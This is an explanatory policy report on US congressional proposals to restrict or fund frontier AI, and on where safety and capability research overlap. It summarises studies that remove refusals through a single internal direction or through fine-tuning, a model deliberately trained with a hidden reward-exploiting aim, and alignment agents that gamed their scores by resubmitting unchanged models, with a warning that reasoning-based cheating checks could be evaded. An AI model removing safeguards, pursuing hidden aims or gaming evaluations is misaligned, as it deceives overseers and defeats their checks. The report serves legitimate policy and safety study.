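Congress had still not passed the final defence bill in early December 2026. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that negotiators were preparing to attach three bills on exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Leaders can therefore add other measures late in the process. But the chip controls had unusually broad support, including from the Republican speaker and the House Democratic leader, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

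The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the latest in force, has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). LawAI, a research institute, notes that the act requires the defence department to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying future ones. Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to study the development of very advanced AI and the threats it could pose. The committee must report to Congress by the start of 2027, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

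That work would overlap with Foushee's proposed review. It could also produce better tests of whether a model threatens human control, which Congress would need before basing a ban on such a finding. In the meantime, department officials keep wide discretion over the systems they buy.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, so a similar amendment may have a better chance of reaching the House floor in 2027. Lau and colleagues also describe a new House caucus on AI safety led by members of both parties. Its members could revise the text before filing it again and could easily add a protection for testing.

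### Other AI clauses in 2025 and 2026

Other members of Congress have proposed funding limits to challenge the government's policy on AI. The GUARDRAILS Act, H.R. 8031, would repeal President Trump's December 2025 order on a national AI policy and bar agencies from spending federal money on it, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 8031*. Representative Maxine Waters's January 2026 spending amendment likewise concerned state AI law. A ban on funding a named order needs no technical test of a model, because an official can usually tell whether money is being used to carry out the order, but it does not restrict the training of dangerous models.

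In August 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi proposed a restriction based on where AI comes from. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* would have required a federal council to list AI produced or developed by foreign adversaries. The government would have published the list, so researchers could have checked it before applying for money. But a model's country of origin is weak evidence of whether it would obey its operators, and an American model with the same faults as a listed one would not have been on the list.

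Representative Brad Sherman proposed expanding a definition in the same 2027 defence bill that Foushee wanted to amend. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would have included AI that "may possess" the ability to cause widespread loss of human oversight, as well as AI with possible signs of self-awareness or ambition. The amendment did not restrict spending. It would have been even harder than Foushee's text to turn into a spending restriction, because researchers have no agreed test for self-awareness, whereas they can test whether a model disables a shutdown command.

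In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, where AI does most of the work of creating its successors. As in the budget rule for nuclear weapons research, broad wording would do less harm in these requirements than in a ban. The requirements could also cover companies that take no defence money, which Foushee's restriction could not.

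## Who pays for frontier AI training and for safety research

Private companies pay for nearly all frontier AI training in the United States, so Congress could not stop it just by withholding federal money. A funding restriction could control training at the national laboratories, under defence contracts and in federally funded university projects. To control training that companies fund themselves, Congress would have to attach conditions to their government business or ban the training directly, as a bill introduced in September 2026 would do.

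### Company money and federal money

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned at the start of 2025 to spend a combined total of about $320 billion that year, mostly on data centres and their chips. By September 2026 AI companies were "investing hundreds of billions of dollars" in the technology, according to the press release for that month's bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

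Federal spending on AI is roughly a hundredth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2025. Civilian agencies put about $1.7 billion into AI research and development in fiscal 2022, and the Defense Department requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025. In 2021 a federal commission urged Congress to raise the civilian figure to $32 billion a year by 2026, which would still have been only a tenth of the companies' planned spending.

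The programmes closest to AI safety are much smaller. In fiscal 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The centre tests frontier models, some before release, under voluntary agreements with developers.

University researchers can apply for time on large computers through the National AI Research Resource. Its planners estimated in January 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later, relying partly on computing time and other help donated by companies.

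Defence contracts bring more money to the leading developers, but not enough to fund frontier training. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. If the department spent every dollar, the total would be $800 million, or 0.25 percent of what the four technology companies planned to spend that year.

### The price of a training run

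The cost of a training run shows which projects a federal grant could pay for. Suppose an AI chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. The number of chip-hours is then:

chip-hours = training compute ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600)

| Training compute | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 69,000 | $140,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $140 million |

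These figures cover one successful run and leave out salaries, data and failed attempts. A good university grant could pay for 10²³ FLOP, the threshold in Foushee's defence amendment, but few academic grants could pay for 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the September bill. A restriction with a high compute threshold would therefore not affect most university work, but there would also be little federally funded training for it to stop.

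The national laboratories are the main exception. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Livermore, has more than 40,000 processors suited to AI. The Energy Department bought it for about $600 million, mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. If each processor produced as much useful output as in the table, the machine could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the department to build an AI platform for science on its supercomputers, so the laboratories may do more training in future. Congress could stop a training run on El Capitan with a single clause, because the government owns the machine and pays the staff.

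### Who funds safety research

Companies probably pay for the largest share of alignment, evaluation and interpretability research, since they employ large teams and own the computers, but they do not report this spending in a comparable way. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, but it dissolved the team less than a year later. Such a promise, even if kept in full, is hard to compare with a grant because companies do not publish a price for the computing time they use themselves.

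Governments and charities publish more, though mostly as announcements that cover different periods:

| Funder | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| British government | £100 million in 2023 | Starting the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute |
| Open Philanthropy, a US charitable funder | About $40 million, offered in early 2025 | Technical AI safety research |
| National Science Foundation, with Open Philanthropy | $20 million, announced in 2023 | University research on safe learning systems |
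| US Congress | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2024 | The AI Safety Institute |

One charity's 2025 call for proposals was larger than the two American programmes combined, and the charity helped fund one of them. The British government has spent more on testing models than Congress has set aside for the American centre. Federal agencies fund other relevant work, such as DARPA's research on explaining how models reach their outputs, but nobody publishes a reliable total for safety alone.

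### Where the losses would fall

Opponents of a funding restriction could argue that it would do more damage to publicly funded safety research than to private training. Measured in dollars of private training stopped, that is almost certainly true, because the restriction would stop none. It is harder to say whether safety research as a whole would lose a larger share of its funding than hazardous training would. Two quantities decide the answer:

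share lost = federal share of the funding × fraction of federal projects that stop

Suppose the government funds 1% of hazardous training and 10% of safety research. A restriction that stops all the hazardous training it funds would cut total hazardous training by 1%. If cautious officials also drop one in ten of the safety projects it funds, total safety research falls by 1% too. If they drop more, safety research loses a larger share than hazardous training does. But if the government funds only 2% of safety research, officials would have to drop half of those projects for the two losses to be equal.

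These percentages are assumptions. The figure for training is probably too high, because most federal AI research has nothing to do with hazardous training. With a lower figure, the losses in safety research would more easily exceed those in training, so the argument is plausible even if the chilling effect is modest. A safety exception that officials trusted could reverse the result.

On the same assumptions, at least nine-tenths of safety research would continue, because companies, charities and foreign governments pay for it. The rest could still be hard to replace. A government tester can use classified information about nuclear or biological weapons to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous, and a charity cannot give its grantees access to that information. University researchers can also publish findings that embarrass a developer, which may be hard for the developer's own employees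 to do.

The spending figures also have limits. Company capital spending pays for data centres that serve customers as well as those that train models. The civilian research total includes projects, such as medical imaging, that raise no concern about losing control of AI. Neither total includes classified intelligence spending, which the government could use for hazardous training without public knowledge. A small sum can also matter a great deal if it pays for the only team doing a certain test.

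### Conditions that follow the recipient

Congress could pressure companies that do private training by refusing to do business with them. An ordinary procurement ban only bars agencies from buying a particular product, so a company could sell the government a safer model while training a hazardous one for other customers.

A broader ban would also apply to the supplier's other activities. Congress passed one in 2018, in section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019. It barred agencies from buying telecommunications equipment made by Huawei and certain other Chinese companies. It also barred them from contracting with any company that used such equipment as an important part of any system, even in work unrelated to the government. An AI version could bar agencies from contracting with any company that does hazardous training anywhere.

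The threat of losing government contracts would be stronger against large cloud companies than their AI contracts alone suggest. In 2022 the Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. Still, a company that expected to earn far more from frontier AI might give up the government's business. Officials would then press Congress for waivers to keep suppliers the military depends on, which could weaken the threat.

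Universities depend much more on federal money and would find that money harder to refuse. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a ban on sex discrimination in federally funded education applied only to the specific programme receiving the money. Congress responded in 1988 by extending the ban, along with other civil rights conditions, to all of a college's operations. The 2026 policy on dangerous virus research takes a milder form of this approach by requiring universities with federal life sciences grants to report risky projects that others fund.

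An institution-wide condition could harm AI safety research more than a plain funding restriction would. A university team could still use a charity's money to train a model organism under a plain restriction, but under an institution-wide condition that project could endanger every federal grant the university holds, including those for cancer research and physics. University lawyers would have good reason to advise against accepting the charity's money unless the law clearly protected the project.

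### What the Constitution allows

The Supreme Court gives Congress wide freedom to decide what its grants pay for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court voted five to four to uphold regulations that barred doctors in federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one. It reasoned that the government could fund one activity without funding another. Clinics could still provide abortions and speak about them, as long as they kept that work physically and financially separate from the funded project.

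A ban on using grant money for hazardous training would easily satisfy *Rust*, because the university could still do the training with other money. But the Court also described universities as a traditional place of free expression, where overly broad or vague funding conditions that restrict speech might be unlawful. A researcher could cite that passage if a grant forbade her to discuss or publish certain findings.

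*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) limited funding conditions that go beyond the funded project. A law on HIV funding forbade recipients to spend federal money promoting prostitution and required most of them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Health groups challenged the policy requirement, and the Supreme Court struck it down by six votes to two. Congress could choose which activities to fund but could not use the grant to make an organisation adopt the government's view.

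Congress would risk losing in court if it required every grantee to declare that frontier AI should be banned. A condition against carrying out hazardous training would be more likely to survive a challenge because it concerns conduct. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities whose law schools shut out military recruiters. The Court held that the law regulated what universities did and left them free to say what they liked about the military.

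A direct ban raises a harder First Amendment question than a funding cutoff because researchers cannot avoid it by finding other funding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected expression, but recognised that the government may have more room to regulate what the code does. Model parameters are harder to treat as speech than source code, because people do not normally read them to learn an author's ideas. A ban on running a training programme would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on publishing an alignment method or interpretability results.

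Judges also tolerate vague wording more readily in a grant programme than in a criminal law. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a vague requirement that arts funding take "decency" into account, partly because the government was acting as a patron. Under a vague criminal ban, someone could go to prison without fair warning. Congress would therefore need to define hazardous training more precisely in a direct ban than in a funding restriction, though bad wording in either could scare officials away from safety research.

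### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a direct ban instead of a funding cutoff. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would apply to private companies whether or not they take federal money.

The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It defines this as any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or take away its power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

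The sponsors narrowed the first definition before introducing the bill. The September summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered a system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. AI that only equalled people could therefore have been illegal. The press release for the introduced bill refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.

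The bill would also pause development of "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan. By the usual formula, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 24 trillion fragments of text would reach this threshold. The threshold is a hundred times higher than the one in Foushee's amendment, and many smaller models would remain below it. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced systems.

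The bill also bans AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says that the bill lists six such traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to hack. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions.

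Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that certain company decision-makers, and people with no connection to a company, could be held liable for reckless violations. Recklessness normally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, along with assets and intellectual property connected with the violation.

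### Possessing and funding a dangerous model

The words "possess" and "fund" in this bill could harm safety researchers more than any spending restriction. An interpretability researcher who kept a copy of a model that can deceive people could be possessing a banned system, and a charity that paid for her study might be funding one. Training a small model to deceive, in order to test a remedy, could count as development even if the training used far less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

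The sponsors' press release and their earlier summary do not mention an exception for safety research, although summaries of this length often omit exceptions. According to both, the new department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. Somebody would have to possess a dangerous system to test or correct it, so the sponsors evidently expect some authorised work of this kind. That helps a government tester or a company supervised by the department more than an independent university team.

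The department could also require companies to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. Independent researchers might be able to work under this system if the department licensed laboratories to hold banned models for study. But the pause would begin before the department existed, and an unlicensed researcher facing criminal penalties would be unlikely to rely on a favourable reading of the law.

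### Supporters and critics

The sponsors argue that companies should not decide for themselves how much risk to take. Sanders said people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, and Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Some AI company employees endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* in the Los Angeles Times. Such employees know the technology well, but their support is not evidence of how the bill's wording would work.

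Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would ban AI that companies already use. The sponsors' press release says that current models can hack into computers and automate research, and the bill lists both abilities as banned traits. In November, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Lawyers could dispute whether that is a "great" acceleration, but Reason points out that the ban would cover a system that automates research either way.

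The sponsors could reply that they intend to cover some current systems. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" certain dangerous capabilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of people. He also said it would not pause all AI systems and he hoped for medical breakthroughs. The bill can do both only if officials can tell ordinary models from those with a banned trait. That is difficult when the trait is deception, because a tester can get many otherwise useful models to mislead someone.

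Daniel Castro (2026) of ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objected that a ban would give up advances in medicine and science, as well as lower costs for families. This would be a serious loss, but its size depends on how many of those benefits need systems above the limits. He made this statement on the day of the announcement, 20 days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, supports a new agency and is open to a temporary pause. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he opposes a permanent ban that only Congress could undo, and warns that because AI is hard to measure, authoritarian officials could manipulate the rules. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre that would allow more capable systems once developers had shown an independent authority, "with high assurance", that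 they could control them. Companies would then have more reason to pay for alignment and evaluation than under a permanent ban, because showing that they could control a system would allow them to build it.

Critics also ask what happens if other countries do not pause. Sanders wants an agreement with China and cites the nuclear talks between Reagan and Gorbachev. The bill would make such agreements American policy, but the domestic pause would take effect without one. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

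### Prospects after the elections

The sponsors said the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats then won both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for the pause, federal regulation and the permanent ban. Landes warns in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the party may not unite behind 20-year prison sentences and that Senate procedure remains an obstacle. Both bills were still in committee after the election. They will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

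President Trump is the larger obstacle. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and not rein it in. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Landes also notes that voters passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres in November, but those campaigns mostly concerned electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so they are weak evidence of support for a ban on AI research.

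Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could attract some Republicans. The shorter bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement. Reason notes that the current bill uses the term once without defining it. Foushee did try to separate self-improvement from routine training in a defence amendment.

A funding restriction may have a better chance of becoming law than either bill. The new majorities will write the annual spending bills, which a president cannot easily veto, as the 1992 limits on nuclear testing showed. The restriction would still not affect private AI training unless it included conditions on contractors.

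### Bills that would pay for safety work

Other members of Congress want more testing and research. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which would create an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI. The bill's text says the programme should give Congress evidence for regulating AI as it approaches human-level ability. The department already has secure laboratories and nuclear weapons experts, so it could test dangers that universities cannot easily study.

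*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Representative Brad Sherman's office, describes a bill that addresses a different danger, AI that develops objectives of its own. The document claims that "virtually no research" is being done on preventing self-aware AI with such ambitions. That is fair if it refers only to self-awareness, but charities and companies already pay for a good deal of work on models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. A law that funded only research on self-aware AI could miss much of that work, because a model does not have to be self-aware to resist shutdown.

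A House discussion draft would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation part of a wider system of regulation. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office lists definitions for frontier developers, critical safety incidents and "independent verification organizations". If developers had to pay those organisations to check their models, some evaluation work would no longer depend on annual appropriations. But the organisations would depend on the companies they examine for income, so the law would need to stop developers from replacing a strict examiner with a lenient one.

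The CREATE AI Act, introduced in successive Congresses, would put the National AI Research Resource into law. More computing time would help university safety researchers, but they would compete for it with other AI researchers, and a general computing programme would not guarantee safety projects a share. Foushee's proposal to let NIST fund outside research on AI risks was aimed more directly at safety research, but neither measure would itself provide any money.

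## Where safety research and capability research use the same training

Congress could reserve grants or computing time for AI safety, but officials would have to decide which projects qualify, and they often could not tell from the training alone. Researchers use the same methods to make a model safer and to make it more useful. Some safety projects make a copy of a model more dangerous in order to study it. The overlap with capability research is greatest for training on human preferences and smallest for studies that only examine a finished model.

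### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. It began as alignment research. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach a simulated robot goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as doing a good backflip. They showed people pairs of short clips of the robot and asked which was better. About 900 of these judgements were enough to teach it to do a backflip.

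Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe the steps for a language model:

1. People compare answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The language model answers many more questions, and software adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

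The reward model usually turns scores into predictions with this formula:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. Developers usually also penalise the language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it might learn to give strange answers that the reward model overrates.

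A reward model gives each answer a single score, which cannot separate safety from usefulness. One person may prefer an answer because it declines to help with a crime, and another person may prefer an answer because its code works. Both judgements train the same reward model, and training with that model's scores then changes the same parameters in the language model.

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed how much more useful this training could make a model. It introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Training the largest InstructGPT model added about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2%, to the compute used to train GPT-3. A compute limit that ignored small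 additional runs would therefore miss the step that turned a text predictor into a useful assistant.

Preference training can also serve purposes unrelated to safety. Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools" and warn that governments can use them for censorship. They cite a report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A grant for better preference training could make models safer, more useful and easier to censor. An agency could not pay for only the safety improvement, but it could require researchers to measure safety and general ability separately.

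### Reading a model and building a better one

Interpretability researchers can learn a lot from a model without training it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared the numbers inside each of 13 open chat models when it received harmful and harmless requests. In each model, they found a single pattern that largely controlled whether it refused. Strengthening the pattern made the model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made the model comply with harmful ones. The finding showed developers how fragile their safeguards were, but people could also use it to remove those safeguards.

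Other researchers have since used the finding to make models safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. The agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to the refusal pattern. They also worked on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. According to Anthropic, the AI company where some of this work took place, the agents adjusted the model's internal numbers while it generated answers, then trained it on those less sycophantic answers.

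Engineers can also use interpretability findings to improve capability. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described small circuits, called induction heads, that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used tasks based on this ability to find out why a rival design for language models performed worse than the standard one. They then built a design that did better on the tasks. A small model that combined it with parts of the standard design predicted text slightly better than a standard model of the same size.

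An agency could fund the study of existing circuits without funding the new design, because the two projects have separate budgets. But it could not stop engineers from using the study's published findings, so a ban on research that "could lead to" more capable models could also cover interpretability research.

### Testing a model at its worst

A model can score badly on a test of dangerous skills because it lacks the skills, refuses to answer, or does not have the right tools. Testers who confuse these explanations may approve a dangerous model whose only protection is that it refuses. Testers therefore try to draw out the model's best performance. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that testing before such a release should include changes that a malicious person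 could feasibly make.

OpenAI ran this kind of test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing. They also trained it to become as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They imagined an attacker with technical experts and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

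In biology, testing only the released version would have been misleading. That version scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. With the additional training, the model exceeded the experts' score of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, even though some of the training had targeted that weakness.

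Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, a model OpenAI had already released. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which for biology means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, often by a small margin. But Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same harmful training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the existing danger.

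The hacking experiment changed gpt-oss much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 competition exercises and kept the professional-level ones for testing. Its score on those rose slightly, within the margin of error. In more realistic simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, which gpt-oss had already practised extensively before the experiment.

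OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached the High level in either field, and this contributed to the company's decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that larger training sets or better tools might have drawn out more ability. Their result also applies only to a 2025 model. They warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High level.

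The experiment used capability research methods for a safety purpose. For a time, OpenAI had a model better at hazardous biology than the one it released. The experiment was meant to find out whether the altered model would stay below o3, so nobody could have been certain beforehand that it would. Unlike the MERS virus adapted to mice, a model with better biology skills could help someone harm people.

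Tests can also become training material. In the hacking experiment, the model trained on the easier exercises and was tested on the harder ones. If a federal grant pays for a difficult new hacking test, a developer who obtains the questions and an automatic way to score the answers could use them to train a model to hack better. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk but makes it harder for outsiders to check the test.

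### Models with a deliberate flaw

A model organism lets researchers practise finding a flaw they know is there. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, even where those models make mistakes. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed mistakes, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. The model also began to exploit mistakes it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

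Four teams then examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that could inspect its parameters and training data discovered the hidden aim, using interpretability methods, searches of the training data and careful questioning. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the aim.

This is evidence that auditors can find a hidden aim, and it suggests they need more access than an ordinary customer has. But four teams and one model are a small sample. The training data also contained documents describing the flaw, and there might be no such clue in the training data of a model that developed a hidden aim by accident.

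The project did little to advance general capability. The researchers altered an existing model, and the main change was that it did things like adding unnecessary chocolate to recipes. Somebody could misuse similar training to give a model a harmful secret aim, but preference training will usually do more to produce a powerful product.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested whether models could help alignment researchers as much. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. Earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help.

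Chen and colleagues' study, published in August 2026, covered ten failures, including deception, privacy violations and power seeking. For each, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then received the model's scores on three to five public safety tests, shared them with the other agents and tried again. The agents were not allowed to train models on test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and another AI system checked their code for violations.

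Chen and colleagues measured progress on each test as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If training raises a score from 60 to 90 out of 100, it closes 75% of the gap. A method's combined score for one failure was the geometric mean of these shares across the tests (the shares multiplied together, then a root taken). A method that left any one test unimproved received zero, so agents could not succeed by improving only the easiest test.

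According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on each. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours but could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each group of agents was judged on the best of roughly 150 attempts. In Anthropic's most striking comparison, the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and humans closed 20%, but those figures compare the agents' best methods with the average human one. The agents' method did only 20% better than the best human proposal for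 reducing deception.

Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of agents cheating among 1,601 attempts. In most, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these cases produced a method that the study reported as its best. But the check for cheating depended on reading the agents' written reasoning, and an agent more determined to cheat might not reveal its plans there.

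In a separate trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Both figures come from the same automated audit whose scores Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve, so they may overstate how well its method worked. They also cover only the ten failures in the study. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were close in general ability, at 156 and 158 on an index of AI capabilities, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a model could align a much stronger successor.

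### Does funding these agents fund automated AI research?

A grant for agents like these would fund some research that developers could also use to improve capabilities. The agents read papers, propose training methods, run experiments and learn from the scores. If someone replaced the safety tests with tests of mathematics or programming, much of the software could search for ways to make a model more capable. Anthropic has published the software so that others can build on it.

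A grant that only paid to use an existing agent on safety problems would probably give capability research little extra help, however, because developers already have models that contribute to AI research and the grant would not pay to train a better one. A grant to make the agents better researchers could help it more. Chen and colleagues propose work on predicting which experiments will succeed and deciding when to stop a failing one. Both would help alignment research, but a company could use the same improvements to develop more powerful models faster.

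Capability research might gain more than safety research from such improvements. Chen and colleagues expect some alignment failures to appear only during tasks that last for days, so each experiment could take a long time. They worry that alignment will progress more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. An agent that learns quickly from clear scores would then be most useful to capability researchers.

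The study's rules do not settle whether its methods improved safety without also improving capability. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's score on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but not methods that raised those scores. Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", while the paper says more cautiously that they "largely" preserved capability, and neither claim rules out gains.

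A compute limit would not help separate the two uses. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, 30 minutes of training takes about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Even 1,600 such attempts would need about 1% of the 10²³ FLOP in Foushee's defence amendment. The same would be true if the agents were trying to improve programming skills instead.

### Measuring safety separately from capability

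Researchers can sometimes show that a safety gain is more than a by-product of general progress. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether popular safety tests measured anything different from capability. The title means presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, as a company might do to improve its image or a researcher to win a grant.

They combined the results of 12 capability tests into one score for each model, choosing the weighting that captured as much of the difference between models as possible. For their 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and again by each safety test, with better safety always counting as a higher rank, and compared the two rankings. When no models tie, the standard formula is:

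correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Safety test | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
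| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to obtain harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

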